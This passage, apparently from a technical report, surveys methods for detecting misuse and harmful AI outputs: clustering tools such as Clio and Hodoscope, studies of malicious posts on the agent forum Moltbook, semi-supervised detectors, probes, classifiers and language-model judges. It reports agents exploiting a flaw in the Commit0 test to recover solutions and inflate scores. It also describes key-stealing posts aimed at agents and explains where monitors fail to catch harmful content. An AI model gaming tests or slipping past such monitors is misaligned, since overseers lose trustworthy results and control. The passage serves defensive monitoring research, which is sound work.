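Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't determine a user's intentions and may miss misuse spread over requests to different models. They say Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and that a pattern may exist even if Clio doesn't show it. They treat clusters as leads for investigation. At the time, Anthropic did not automatically ban or restrict accounts based on clusters alone.

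Anthropic has continued to use Clio. In the cases described in its *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), investigators combined Clio with classifiers and hierarchical summarization, which condenses many conversations into summaries of summaries, so the cases do not show how much clustering contributed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance, fraud and cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, and investigators then review the activity. Such reports cannot establish recall because they describe only the operations that someone found.

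*Hodoscope* (2026) extends the approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks through many separate actions. The tool summarises each action without task-specific details, embeds the summaries and highlights behaviour that is more common in one group than in others. A person then reviews the highlighted actions. Researchers used it to find a flaw in Commit0, a programming test. The test left old versions of the code accessible, so agents could recover the correct solutions, which inflated the scores of five models.

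The method can reveal misbehaviour that nobody has described in advance, but only if some groups misbehave more often than others. If all the models in Min and colleagues' audit share a bias, for example, the comparison shows no difference.

### Clustering posts already classified as malicious

Two studies from 2026 examined Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Its agents follow instructions written by people. People can also post through the agents' accounts, so an unknown share of the posts are not AI outputs.

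For *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) had a language model classify 228,684 posts. The model labelled 3,378 of them malicious, meaning scams, password theft and similar attacks. A security expert checked these posts, which can catch false alarms but not malicious posts that the model labelled benign. The researchers then clustered the 3,378 posts, so the algorithm only had to sort attacks by kind.

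Even so, 752 of the malicious posts (22.26%) were in none of the 74 clusters. These posts included attempts to steal access keys and inject malicious code, as did the clusters. A reviewer who read only the clusters would have missed all 752, although the language model had already identified them as malicious.

The clusters did reveal repetition, both within accounts and across them. In 16 of the 74 clusters, including the largest, a trading scam with 207 posts, one or two accounts wrote all the posts. Another cluster, of 112 posts with cryptocurrency scam links, came from 112 accounts. Counting posts per account would make the trading scam stand out, but connecting the posts with scam links requires comparing posts from different accounts.

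Repetition was also visible in the timing of posts. Two accounts published 7,179 spam posts on 31 January, 4,999 of them in one minute. Timestamps make such a burst obvious, but an embedding of the text does not contain them.

10a Labs also clustered 4,943 posts from the whole site without first removing the benign ones, but included only posts with more than 50 comments. This filter probably excluded most malicious posts, since posts averaged more than 50 comments in only seven of the 74 malicious clusters. The resulting 98 clusters mostly grouped posts by subject, such as agents' memory, software security and cryptocurrency trading.

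Malicious posts often appeared within ordinary discussions of such subjects. One looked like a three-minute guide to joining a service, but 10a Labs found that the software it recommended would steal the agent's access keys. If the post does not describe what the software does, the information needed to recognize it as malicious is missing from the text.

### When attack and defence share a vocabulary

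The second study, *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), collected 1.3 million Moltbook posts and used keyword patterns to select 587 texts related to security attacks. It embedded these with MiniLM and clustered them with HDBSCAN, which left 381 (64.9%) as noise and grouped the other 206 into nine clusters.

The tightest clusters consisted of repeated attack attempts. In one, 11 posts used the same template for guessing passwords. Another contained 15 posts showing the same failed command and error message. Reading two or three posts from either cluster would be enough to understand the rest, but classifying them would still require a policy on whether a failed attack counts as harmful.

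Other clusters were much harder to judge:

- "Security Practices and Analysis" (9 posts) combined advice on investigating faults, methods for simulating attacks and fictional stories about security.
- "Secure Agent Orchestration" (55 posts) concerned how far the agents in a team should trust one another.
- "Capability-based Security Delegation" (44 posts) discussed giving each agent only the permissions it needs.

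The last two sound defensive, and the advice would suit any company that uses AI agents. But several sample texts referred to "Apex", which Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret as a system of agents for carrying out attacks. Attackers also need reliable agents with limited permissions, so a plan for an attack system can use the same terms as a plan for a customer-service system. A reviewer who relied on the cluster names, which a language model had generated, might have dismissed both clusters as harmless. Reading a sample would reveal some references to Apex, but the reviewer would still have to judge each post separately.

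The same overlap appears in the wider data. Zerhoudi and colleagues started with 44,376 human-labeled posts and used embeddings to give each remaining post or comment the label of the nearest group of examples. Of the items about technology, 66.93% were labeled "safe" and 10.47% "malicious", so neither label would suit a cluster of all the technology items. This method may also undercount harmful posts that look benign, since it labels a malicious post "safe" if the post lies closest to safe examples.

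Overall, Zerhoudi and colleagues classed 7.2% of items as malicious, compared with 1.48% of posts in the 10a Labs study. The studies covered different periods, and the 10a Labs study did not include comments, but a fivefold difference suggests that the labelling method also matters.

An attack described only once, in wording unlike the rest, would probably be among the 381 unclustered texts, along with harmless posts that happened to match the keywords. To find it, a reviewer would have to read almost two-thirds of the collection without clusters to guide the search.

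## Adding labelled examples and trained classifiers

When reviewers do not read every text, a company can use a small number of labels in four ways. It can label a sample from each cluster and apply those labels to the rest of the cluster, train an outlier detector with a few known harmful items, make harm part of the clustering criterion, or train a classifier on harmful and benign texts. All four methods can supply missing labels, but none can raise the limit that the overlap between harmful and benign embeddings sets for every detector.

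### Spreading a label across a cluster

Label spreading takes the least reviewing work. The company clusters its outputs, has a reviewer read a few from each cluster, and gives every item in the cluster the label that fits the sample. If a million outputs fall into 1,000 clusters and the reviewer reads five from each, the company can label all of them after 5,000 readings. This works for spam that forms its own clusters.

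Labelling a whole cluster from a sample of its replies fails when the cluster mixes harmful and benign ones. In a cluster of 1,000 replies about home networks, for example, 10 might explain how to break into someone else's network. A reviewer who reads five at random has a 95% chance of seeing only benign replies, in which case they will label the cluster benign and miss all 10 harmful ones. If the reviewer does find a harmful reply and labels the whole cluster harmful, the system flags 990 benign replies along with the 10. Reading 50 replies raises the chance of finding a harmful one to 40%, but it doesn't show which of the other 950 are harmful.

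If a share p of the replies in a cluster is harmful, flagging the whole cluster gives a precision of p, and passing it misses every harmful reply in it. Smaller clusters help only if the harmful replies are concentrated in some of them. If each reply has its own cluster, the reviewer has to read every reply.

A company can instead use the spread labels to train a detector that scores each item separately, which may correct some of the mistakes. Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried this on surveillance videos in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, copying each video's label to all its parts. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly precision averaged over all levels of recall. DeepSAD, an outlier detector that can use labels, scored 0.453, slightly above the 0.441 of the best method designed for whole-video labels. An isolation forest, which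 uses no labels, scored 0.143.

Clusters of text are probably harder to correct in this way. A burglary can look very different from the empty street earlier in the same video, but replies are grouped into a cluster because their embeddings are close. A detector that uses the same embeddings therefore has little information to separate them.

Wrongly labelling benign items as harmful also tends to damage training more than the opposite mistake. Yao and colleagues found this on tables of numerical data and attribute it to false anomalies distorting the pattern a detector learns. Class sizes may also contribute, because among 1,000 items with 50 anomalies, mislabelling a tenth of the normal items adds 95 false anomalies to the 50 real ones, while mislabelling a tenth of the anomalies removes only five.

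### Training with a few known harmful items

A semi-supervised detector learns from a few labelled anomalies and many unlabelled items, which it treats as mostly normal. DeepSAD, for example, trains a neural network that maps each item to a point. Training tries to minimise a sum that, leaving out constants, adds d² for each unlabelled item and 1/d² for each labelled anomaly, where d is the point's distance from a fixed centre. This moves unlabelled items towards the centre and labelled anomalies away from it. An item's final distance is its outlier score. Unlabelled harmful items also move towards the centre, unless they resemble the labelled anomalies closely enough for the network to move them away too.

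A few labels can improve detection substantially. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 detectors on 57 datasets, most of them numerical tables. With only 1% of the anomalies labelled, most semi-supervised detectors had a higher average AUROC than the best unsupervised one. Most ordinary classifiers needed labels for 10% of the anomalies to do the same. At 1%, the median AUROC was 0.76 for semi-supervised detectors and 0.61 for ordinary classifiers.

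Labels also made detectors less sensitive to repeated anomalies. When Han and colleagues copied the anomalies until there were six times as many, the median AUROC of the unsupervised detectors fell by about 16%, while the median for detectors that used labels hardly changed. Mass-produced spam creates the same problem for outlier scores.

*Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) counts the faulty examples in the training data rather than giving a percentage of the anomalies, where one per cent may be two items or two thousand. With fewer than 20 faulty examples, the nearest-neighbour method and the local outlier factor did best. Detectors that use labels improved greatly at around 30 to 50 faulty examples, while adding more healthy examples usually made little difference. The data were simulated,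 with two or ten measurements per item, and the faults were spread over some 200 small groups. Detecting a single repeated type of fault would probably take fewer labels, and detecting faults in embeddings with hundreds of coordinates may take more.

Yao and colleagues tested how labels affect anomaly detection on text embeddings. In their datasets, taken from ADBench, one class of text counts as normal and texts from the other classes make up 5% of the total, so random scores would give an average precision of about 0.05. DevNet and REPEN are designed to learn from few labelled anomalies, while TabM and CatBoost are general-purpose classifiers.

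| Detector | 1% of anomalies labelled | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevNet | 0.272 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.705 |
| REPEN | 0.134 | 0.344 | 0.618 | 0.741 |
| TabM | 0.278 | 0.478 | 0.520 | 0.552 |
| CatBoost | 0.143 | 0.317 | 0.568 | 0.686 |
| Median of unsupervised detectors | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.093 |

With DevNet or TabM, labelling 1% of the anomalies roughly tripled average precision compared with the median unsupervised detector. Yao and colleagues conclude that specialised detectors are best only when labels are extremely scarce. That fits their results on numerical tables, but on text REPEN, a specialised detector, had the highest score when every anomaly was labelled. Even then it reached only 0.741, on collections where many of the unusual texts are simply about a different subject.

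### How many labels an embedding needs

In the earlier example with 768 coordinates, harm shifted a reply by 3 units (3 standard deviations) in one direction, which was barely detectable from distances. Labels can help find that direction, but how well they do so depends on how many there are.

Suppose a company knows the average embedding of its ordinary traffic, which is nearly all benign, and has n labelled harmful replies. It subtracts the first average from the average of the harmful replies and scores every new reply by its position along the resulting direction. The estimated direction combines the true shift, of squared length 3² = 9, with random error of squared length about 768/n. The expected result is roughly

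AUROC ≈ Φ(9 / √(2 × (9 + 768/n)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Ten labelled replies give about 0.75, 100 give 0.94, and 1,000 give 0.98, about the most that this embedding allows. With ten labels, most of the estimated direction is noise.

This calculation assumes that every harmful reply shifts in the same direction. If ten kinds of harm each had their own direction, the company would need that many labels for each kind. In practice, more labels do not always help. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) applied the same difference between averages to vectors from inside a language model. At one of the points where it took readings, adding curated training data lowered the detection score from 0.811 to 0.736.

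ADBench also includes a case in which labels help less than a good assumption. Han and colleagues generated local anomalies, which are centred in the same places as normal items but have a little over twice the spread. Almost every label-using detector did worse on them than the local outlier factor, however many anomalies were labelled. The anomalies lay in all directions around the normal data, so a few labelled examples were little help in predicting where the next would be. The local outlier factor succeeded because these anomalies were in sparser surroundings than normal items, an advantage it would not have with harmful replies deep inside a crowded benign cluster.

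Labels for conspicuous harms may not help with subtle ones. Yao and colleagues trained detectors on anomalies far from the normal data, then added new types that lay closer to it to the test data. DevNet and similar detectors did best when the test contained only familiar types, but fell behind general-purpose classifiers as the share of new types grew. In one dataset, DevNet scored the familiar anomalies high and the new ones near zero. A company that labels only the harmful replies its existing filters have caught faces a similar problem, because those replies are likely to be the conspicuous ones.

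### Making harm part of the clustering criterion

Label spreading forms clusters first and assesses harm afterwards. Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues at IBM combined the two steps in *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) to find subjects on which a language model tends to give harmful answers. They assembled AttaQ, a collection of questions meant to provoke such answers, and put them to five models. Another model, trained on human preferences, scored each answer for harmlessness from 0 to 1. Its input included the question, because an address may be harmless as a restaurant's location but harmful as the answer to a question about where an executive lives.

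They embedded only the questions and compared four ways to cluster them. The simplest ran HDBSCAN on the embeddings and kept the clusters with a low median harmlessness score. If 30 of 100 questions in a cluster drew harmful answers, the median could still be high, and the method would then discard all 100. The second method removed the questions that drew harmless answers and clustered the rest. This could make a mostly safe subject look like a weak spot, because the clusters no longer showed how many questions on that subject had drawn harmless answers.

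The third method added the harmlessness scores h to the distance between two questions:

d(i, j) = semantic distance + 0.1 × (hᵢ + hⱼ)

Two questions with a semantic distance of 0.15 have a new distance of 0.17 if both answers scored 0.1, and 0.33 if both scored 0.9. Questions that drew harmful answers therefore lie in relatively crowded regions, where HDBSCAN is more likely to form clusters.

The fourth method repeatedly merged the two closest clusters, A and B, unless this would mix answers with different scores. It measured the mixing by

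Δ = (|A| + |B|) × Var(A ∪ B) − |A| × Var(A) − |B| × Var(B)

where |A| is the number of questions in A and Var(A) the variance of their harmlessness scores. It merged the clusters only if Δ was below 0.01. For two single questions, Δ is half the squared difference between their scores, so they could merge only if the scores differed by less than about 0.14.

Kour and colleagues then examined the five most harmful clusters from each method. For the model MPT, these clusters had an average harmlessness of 0.45 with the simplest method and 0.13 with the fourth. The fourth method gave the lowest average for four of the five models, partly because it formed its clusters using the same harmlessness scores that were later used to grade them.

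As with Clio's concern scores, a reviewer could find individual harmful answers by sorting the scores, without any clusters. The clusters add a description of the subjects on which a model is weak, which helps developers decide what to fix. AttaQ contains only attacks, so the experiment did not test whether the method can pick out harmful answers in ordinary traffic.

### Learning from pairs that differ little

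A classifier learns whatever separates its harmful examples from its benign ones. If the harmful examples are mostly about weapons and the benign ones mostly about cooking, it can succeed by recognising the subject. Near-identical pairs, such as the earlier instructions for getting into your own router and into a neighbour's, remove this shortcut because subject and style do little to distinguish the two examples.

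In the 768-coordinate example, suppose the two texts in each pair differ by 3 units in the direction of harm and by small random amounts elsewhere (standard deviation 0.3 per coordinate). Averaging the differences over only ten pairs would then give an AUROC of about 0.94, the same as using 100 unpaired harmful replies. But whoever produces the pairs must know the harm well enough to add or remove it with a small edit. If the embedding model gives both texts in a pair almost the same embedding, training a classifier on those embeddings will not help.

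Contrastive training changes the embedding model itself, moving texts with the same label closer together and texts with different labels apart. Prototypical networks work similarly. In each training round, the network averages the embeddings of a few normal texts into one point, called a prototype, and those of a few unwanted texts into another. It assigns other texts to the nearer prototype, and training adjusts the embedding model to reduce mistakes. *Anomaly Detection in Human Language via Meta-Learning* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2025) tested these networks on spam, COVID fake news and hate speech. The table gives the AUROCs.

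| Method | SMS spam | COVID fake news | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class detector, no labelled anomalies | 0.883 | 0.701 | 0.795 |
| BERT trained as a classifier | 0.927 | 0.764 | 0.821 |
| Prototypical network | 0.951 | 0.807 | 0.854 |
| Prototypical network with mixed rounds | 0.972 | 0.853 | 0.901 |

A quarter of the rounds were mixed, with normal texts from one collection and unwanted texts from another. Singla and colleagues believe this taught the network to rely less on a text's subject.

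These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Singla and colleagues say the method needs only five to ten unwanted examples, but in the final test they computed the spam prototype from all 144 labelled spam messages. They also trained the networks on other texts from the same three collections. When they left the fake news out of the first stage of training and then adapted the network with a few examples, the AUROC was about 0.80, compared with 0.76 for the BERT classifier. The best network still wrongly flagged some harsh but non-hateful tweets, such as one that called something stupid and used the word "hate".

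### Why probes can fail on new data

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the vectors the model computes as it processes text. Because the model computes these vectors anyway, running a probe takes little extra computation. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how well probes recognise harmful prompts, so its results concern users' requests rather than models' outputs.

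The researchers used seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each prompt, they took the last token's vector from the model's final layer. They trained a support vector machine on these vectors to separate one collection of harmful prompts from one collection of benign prompts. Its accuracy was over 98% on other prompts from the same two collections.

The probes usually failed on new collections of prompts. They detected 0% to 31% of the harmful prompts from HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those from AdvBench. They also flagged 5% to 21% of the benign prompts in Dolly, another new collection. One probe on the largest Gemma model flagged about 10% of the Dolly prompts but none of the harmful prompts from HarmBench.

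Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace only the harmful words in each prompt, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o rephrased the rewrites, the probes correctly classified at least 83% of them as harmless. The phrasing of the requests had therefore influenced the probes more than their content did. Individual words also had an effect, because the probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts such as "How to kill a Python process". A classifier based on counts of words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on familiar data, so separating harmful from harmless prompts in that data did not require an understanding of harm.

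Wang and colleagues' evidence does not establish their conclusion that the problem is inherent in probing. Each probe was trained on one harmful and one benign collection, with at most 500 prompts from each, so it could succeed just by recognising which collection a prompt came from. Other kinds of classifier and other layers did no better, but the training data was equally narrow. The probes were not trained on the harmless rewrites, which would have formed near-identical pairs with the originals. Three of the models also classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly when asked directly whether the prompts were safe. The models could evidently use the distinction, so the probes probably failed because of how they were trained, not because the information was missing.

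### Classifiers in deployed systems

Developers of commercial models train classifiers on far more varied data. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers trained on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks that would work for many different harmful requests.

Their false positive rate depends heavily on the subject and difficulty of the questions. It was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but 26% on those from GPQA, which are written to be difficult even for experts. Larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives while resisting jailbreaks equally well. Anthropic therefore attributes the false positives mainly to the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry, which would mean that the text contains enough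 information to tell harmful from benign outputs, but small classifiers fail to detect it.

The follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports a more favourable result for probes than Wang and colleagues do. The researchers tested probes on jailbreaks that ask for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, the probes resisted these jailbreaks about as well as separate language models trained as classifiers. The probes used activations from all layers and made a prediction at every token, and they performed worse with fewer layers. For a 27-billion-parameter model, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, several orders of magnitude fewer than even a small separate classifier.

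The two results are compatible. The weapons probes had a narrow task and were tested on a fixed set of jailbreaks, while Wang and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on one collection would work on another. Neither study tested benign-looking harmful outputs under a broad policy, such as a campaign leaflet that breaks Anthropic's rules.

Developers often measure the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain harmful content. If every attempt would have succeeded without the classifier, recall is 1 minus this rate. But developers choose attacks of a known kind, so recall may differ for harmful replies to ordinary-looking questions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of probes for Google's models, measures false alarms separately on harmless prompts likely to trigger them and on random traffic with long contexts. The random traffic is used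 only in the final test, not in training, which provides some check on the failure that Wang and colleagues found.

It is also unclear how much a probe adds to a model's own refusals. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* compared probes with refusals at the same false alarm rate and concluded that the probes had no advantage. A benign-looking request that a model fails to refuse may leave little sign of harm in the model's activations.

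### Precision when harm is rare

Trained classifiers have the same trouble with rare harm as outlier scores do. Suppose 100 of a million outputs are harmful, and a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the harmful outputs and 1% of the 999,900 benign ones, or 9,999. That makes 10,089 flags, and the precision is

90 / 10,089 ≈ 0.9%

At one minute per flag, a reviewer would need about 168 hours to find the 90 harmful outputs. The classifier is still far better than chance, because a random sample with the same number of outputs as the classifier flagged would contain only about one harmful output.

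The main remedy is to lower the false positive rate. At the 0.1% rate used in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, if recall stayed at 90%, the classifier would raise about 1,090 flags, with about 8% of them correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%. A classifier that blocks outputs automatically creates no queue for reviewers, but every false positive then denies an answer to someone who did nothing wrong.

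Test sets with many harmful examples hide this problem. Guo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, built a detector for malicious software packages. For each new package, it retrieves similar code from a library of labelled attacks, and a language model compares the two. The detector had a recall of 98.5%, a false positive rate of 0.5% and a precision of 99.5%. These figures imply that about half of the test packages were malicious. If one package in 1,000 were malicious, its precision would be about 16%. Guo and colleagues also warn that trained classifiers go out of date as attackers change their methods, so a company has to keep collecting labels.

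A cascade reduces false alarms by using a second detector. In the design tested for Gemini, a probe that needs little compute scores every output, and those scoring between two thresholds go to a slower language model. Widening the gap between the thresholds sends more outputs to the language model and uses more compute. In the example of a million outputs, if the second detector examined all 10,089 flagged outputs, had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 81 harmful outputs and about 100 benign ones, raising precision to 45%. The same surface features may mislead both detectors, though, so the gain could be much smaller. The ten harmful outputs that the first detector missed would never reach the second.

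## Judging outputs with a language model and wider context

A language-model judge checks whether an output breaks a written policy. It does not use distances between embeddings, so it can catch a harmful output that lies deep inside a benign cluster. But it still needs the information that distinguishes harmful outputs from benign ones, which may be in other messages, in other accounts or nowhere in the company's records.

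### How a judge reaches a verdict

A company gives the judge the policy, the item to assess and any context, such as the user's request or the earlier conversation. The judge writes a short explanation and a verdict, which may be a yes or no, a category of harm, or a score from 0 to 1. If the verdict is a score, the company chooses a threshold, as with any other detector.

Suppose the policy forbids campaign material for real candidates, and the item is the leaflet for a council candidate. The judge might write that the leaflet asks residents to vote for a named person, and score it 0.9. Under a policy that allows campaigning, the judge should score the same leaflet near 0. In the earlier example of the pharmacy and the bookmaker, no program that read only the embeddings could serve both companies, but a judge can because each company supplies its own policy. This requires someone to write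 the policy, but not to label examples.

What else the judge needs depends on how the output resembles benign ones.

| Output | What the judge needs besides the output |
|---|---|
| Leaflet for a council candidate | The rule against campaigning, and whether the candidate is real |
| Translated letter that reveals a novel's ending | The rule about the novel, and enough of the plot to recognise the ending |
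| "The museum opens at ten" | The museum's opening hours |
| "What a punctual railway" | Whether the train was late |
| Search-engine keywords for a spam network | The requests from the other accounts |

A judge is most useful for the leaflet and the letter, where most of the evidence is in the text and a written rule specifies what to look for. It cannot classify the museum, railway or keyword examples from the output alone.

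### Language models compared with 18 unsupervised detectors

*AD-LLM* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can find unusual texts zero-shot, meaning without training for the task. It compared GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with 18 unsupervised detectors. Sixteen detectors used embeddings from BERT or OpenAI's large embedding model, and the other two used the text itself. All 18 learned only from normal texts, with 1,206 to 66,098 in each collection.

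The language models received no sample texts. Their prompt listed the names of the normal categories, and they had to give a brief reason and a score for how likely the text was to be an anomaly. A second version of the prompt also named the anomalous category. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Collection | Unusual texts | Best of 18 detectors | GPT-4o, normal names only | GPT-4o, both names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
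| AG News | World news | 0.923 | 0.933 | 0.929 |
| BBC News | Entertainment news | 0.973 | 0.957 | 0.992 |
| IMDB | Negative film reviews | 0.737 | 0.935 | 0.967 |
| N24 News | Articles about food | 0.832 | 0.767 | 0.990 |
| SMS spam | Spam | 0.940 | 0.794 | 0.986 |

With both names, GPT-4o beat the best detector on every collection, DeepSeek-V3 on four and Llama on three. With only the normal names, GPT-4o beat it on two collections and DeepSeek-V3 on one. Only GPT-4o with both names consistently outperformed the unsupervised detectors, although Yang and colleagues write that both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 do.

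The comparison also puts the language models at a disadvantage in one respect, because it sets them against the best of 18 detectors, and finding the best one requires labels. The 16 embedding-based detectors averaged between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the collection. GPT-4o exceeded that average on all five collections, even when it had only the normal names.

The film reviews are again the closest parallel to benign-looking harmful outputs. GPT-4o scored 0.935 when told that "positive" was the normal category, while the best unsupervised detector scored 0.737 after learning from 17,417 positive reviews. The word "positive" directs the model to the reviewer's attitude, but nothing in the detectors' training data indicated that attitude mattered more than genre, plot or length. A written policy similarly directs a language model judge to the features that matter.

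Naming the unusual category helped most with the articles about food, raising GPT-4o's average precision from 0.33 to 0.90. The 23 normal categories included travel, health and style, any of which could plausibly fit an article about food. The prompt instructed the model to treat a text as normal if it fitted any listed category. A company that describes only what its chatbot is for will have the same difficulty, because a forbidden reply can fit a permitted description such as "help with travel".

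Longer category descriptions usually improved detection but sometimes made it worse. Yang and colleagues had each model write a paragraph about every category and added these paragraphs to the prompt. For the food articles, this raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.767 to 0.879 when the prompt described only the normal categories, but lowered Llama's from 0.878 to 0.790 when the prompt covered both kinds of category. A company that expands its policy should therefore test the new wording on labelled examples before relying on it.

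The models also failed in ways that an outlier score does not. Llama had to give its reason before its score, because otherwise it scored every text 0. It sometimes repeated one sentence until it reached its length limit. OpenAI's safety filters blocked some of GPT-4o's answers about potentially harmful content, including politically sensitive subjects. Yang and colleagues excluded such failures from their results. GPT-4o had only 11 across all the tests, but Llama had 898 in one test of 19,227 texts. A monitoring system needs a way to handle outputs that its judge fails to assess, especially since a safety filter is most likely to block the judge on the outputs that most need assessing.

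It can also be hard to set a low false positive rate when a model writes its scores as text. Yang and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident. If a judge gives its highest score to 0.5% of benign outputs, the only threshold with a false positive rate below 0.5% is one that flags nothing.

*AD-LLM* provides indirect evidence about harm, because its unusual texts are news subjects, negative reviews and spam. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these categories are unusually clear, and the models may have been trained on some of these public texts. However, all three models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. Computation remains an obstacle, because running a large model on every output takes far more of it than calculating an outlier score.

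### Harmful content inside harmless tasks

Chu and colleagues tested harmful content directly, using tasks such as translating and summarising. In one experiment, they asked six models to translate 94 hateful passages, with or without an instruction to check first whether the passage was safe. The instruction reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses by 72 percentage points, to 28%, and the other five models' rates to below 5%. The models could evidently recognise most of the passages as harmful, but often translated them anyway unless the prompt asked for a check.

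That experiment gives no false positive rate for the instruction, because every passage was hateful and a model that refused everything would have had a perfect result. It does suggest that a company should ask for the judgement explicitly, either from the same model or from a separate judge. Using a newer model is no substitute, since GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses 36% of the time across all nine tasks in the main study, compared with 22% for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

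Chu and colleagues also compared several automatic detectors with human judgement. Two people labelled 600 randomly chosen responses and discussed any disagreements. Their agreement before discussion was 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | What it is | Accuracy against the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation API (OpenAI) | Trained classifier | 81% |
| Llama Guard 2 and 3 (Meta) | Language models trained to judge conversations | About 80% |
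| Llama Guard, first version | Language model trained to judge conversations | Below 73% |
| Perspective API (Google) | Trained classifier | Below 73% |

The language-model judges did no better than the best trained classifier. Differences between their policies and OpenAI's rules may have lowered their performance, since the study used OpenAI's rules to define harm, and the Moderation API also follows them. None of these detectors is a large general-purpose model with the policy in its prompt, so the comparison does not show how well such a judge would do.

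An accuracy of 81% may be only about nine percentage points better than flagging nothing. Averaged over the nine models, the Moderation API labelled about 28% of responses harmful. If the human labels contained a similar share, a detector that flagged nothing would have scored about 72%. When Chu and colleagues varied the length and position of the harmful content, they found the detectors too inaccurate and had people label the responses instead. They also found that filters caught more harmful content when they checked a long text in sections.

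Chu and colleagues probably made the detectors' task easier by the way they selected passages. They started with 2,500 candidates written by a language model without safety training and kept the 1,357 that the Moderation API flagged, which would have excluded any harmful passages that looked benign to the API. People then read 400 of the flagged passages and agreed that all were harmful. This check confirms that the API wrongly flagged few passages, but it doesn't measure how many harmful ones were among the 1,143 it rejected.

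The human labels show some of the difficulties a judge has to handle. The two annotators sometimes disagreed because one did not know an obscure slur, or because they differed on how severe a sexual description was. Some responses opened with a refusal and then supplied harmful content, so a judge that relied on the opening words would pass them. In fewer than 1% of cases, the annotators could not decide without more context, and they labelled these cases harmless. One example was a sentence telling someone to go back to a particular region, which could be abuse or travel advice. Ambiguity may be much more common in real traffic, because Chu and colleagues deliberately used severe violations.

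### From one output to a whole account

Some harm is visible only across several outputs. In October 2025, OpenAI reported a case where people had obtained code fragments that were not individually malicious. A judge that assesses each fragment separately can apply the policy perfectly and still miss the project they belong to.

The value of wider context depends on how much more often it occurs with harmful use than with benign use. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

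odds of harm after = odds before × P(evidence | harmful) / P(evidence | benign)

Suppose users ask an AI agent to click on adverts, and 1% of these users run click farms, which generate false clicks to defraud advertisers. The rest test websites. One click looks the same in both cases, so the fraction is 1 and the probability of fraud stays at 1%. Now suppose 90% of click farms, but only 0.1% of testers, click on thousands of other companies' adverts in a week. For an account that does this, the fraction is 900, so the odds of fraud rise from 1:99 to about 9:1, a probability of about 90%.

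Anthropic faced this problem when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the company's solution. In the first stage, a language model summarises each exchange separately, reducing text and images that are sometimes hundreds of thousands of tokens long to a few hundred tokens. The summary includes what the user seemed to want, any real-world consequences, and details such as the languages used.

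In the second stage, a language model reads the summaries together, usually those from a single user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. This is possible because the summaries are much shorter than the exchanges. Three hundred exchanges of 100,000 tokens each would total 30 million tokens, while 300 summaries of 300 tokens each total 90,000. The report describes the types of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative exchanges. The prompt defines several tiers of harm, with examples of each, and the model assigns the account to one of them. Anthropic uses the tier to decide which accounts staff should examine.

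A reviewer reads the report first. If it seems to indicate a violation, the reviewer reads the exchanges it cites and a random sample of the others. The sample provides some protection against a report that cites a few unrepresentative exchanges.

The prompt instructs the model to flag obviously harmful use even if the list of harms does not cover it. This preserves some of the main advantage of clustering, which needs no list. In one case, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, although the instructions did not mention them. That harm is easy to recognise once someone reads the exchange, so this case is weak evidence that the system would notice an unforeseen harm that looked benign.

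Clio searches for patterns across many users, while hierarchical summarization examines individual users in depth. Grouping by user can miss a project divided among several accounts, because each report shows only part of it.

Sumers and colleagues had staff compare summaries of single exchanges with the originals. The staff rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the exchange was harmful. If the model omitted something essential from 2% of its summaries, independently each time, it would spoil about six summaries for a click farm with 300 exchanges, and the pattern would still be obvious. If an account's only violation were in one exchange, the chance of missing it would be 2%, and could be higher if the violation looked like ordinary work.

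The first stage summarises each exchange separately, so it may also discard details that matter only in combination. For example, a small feature shared by several code fragments might seem unimportant in each one. Neither quality rating measures this loss.

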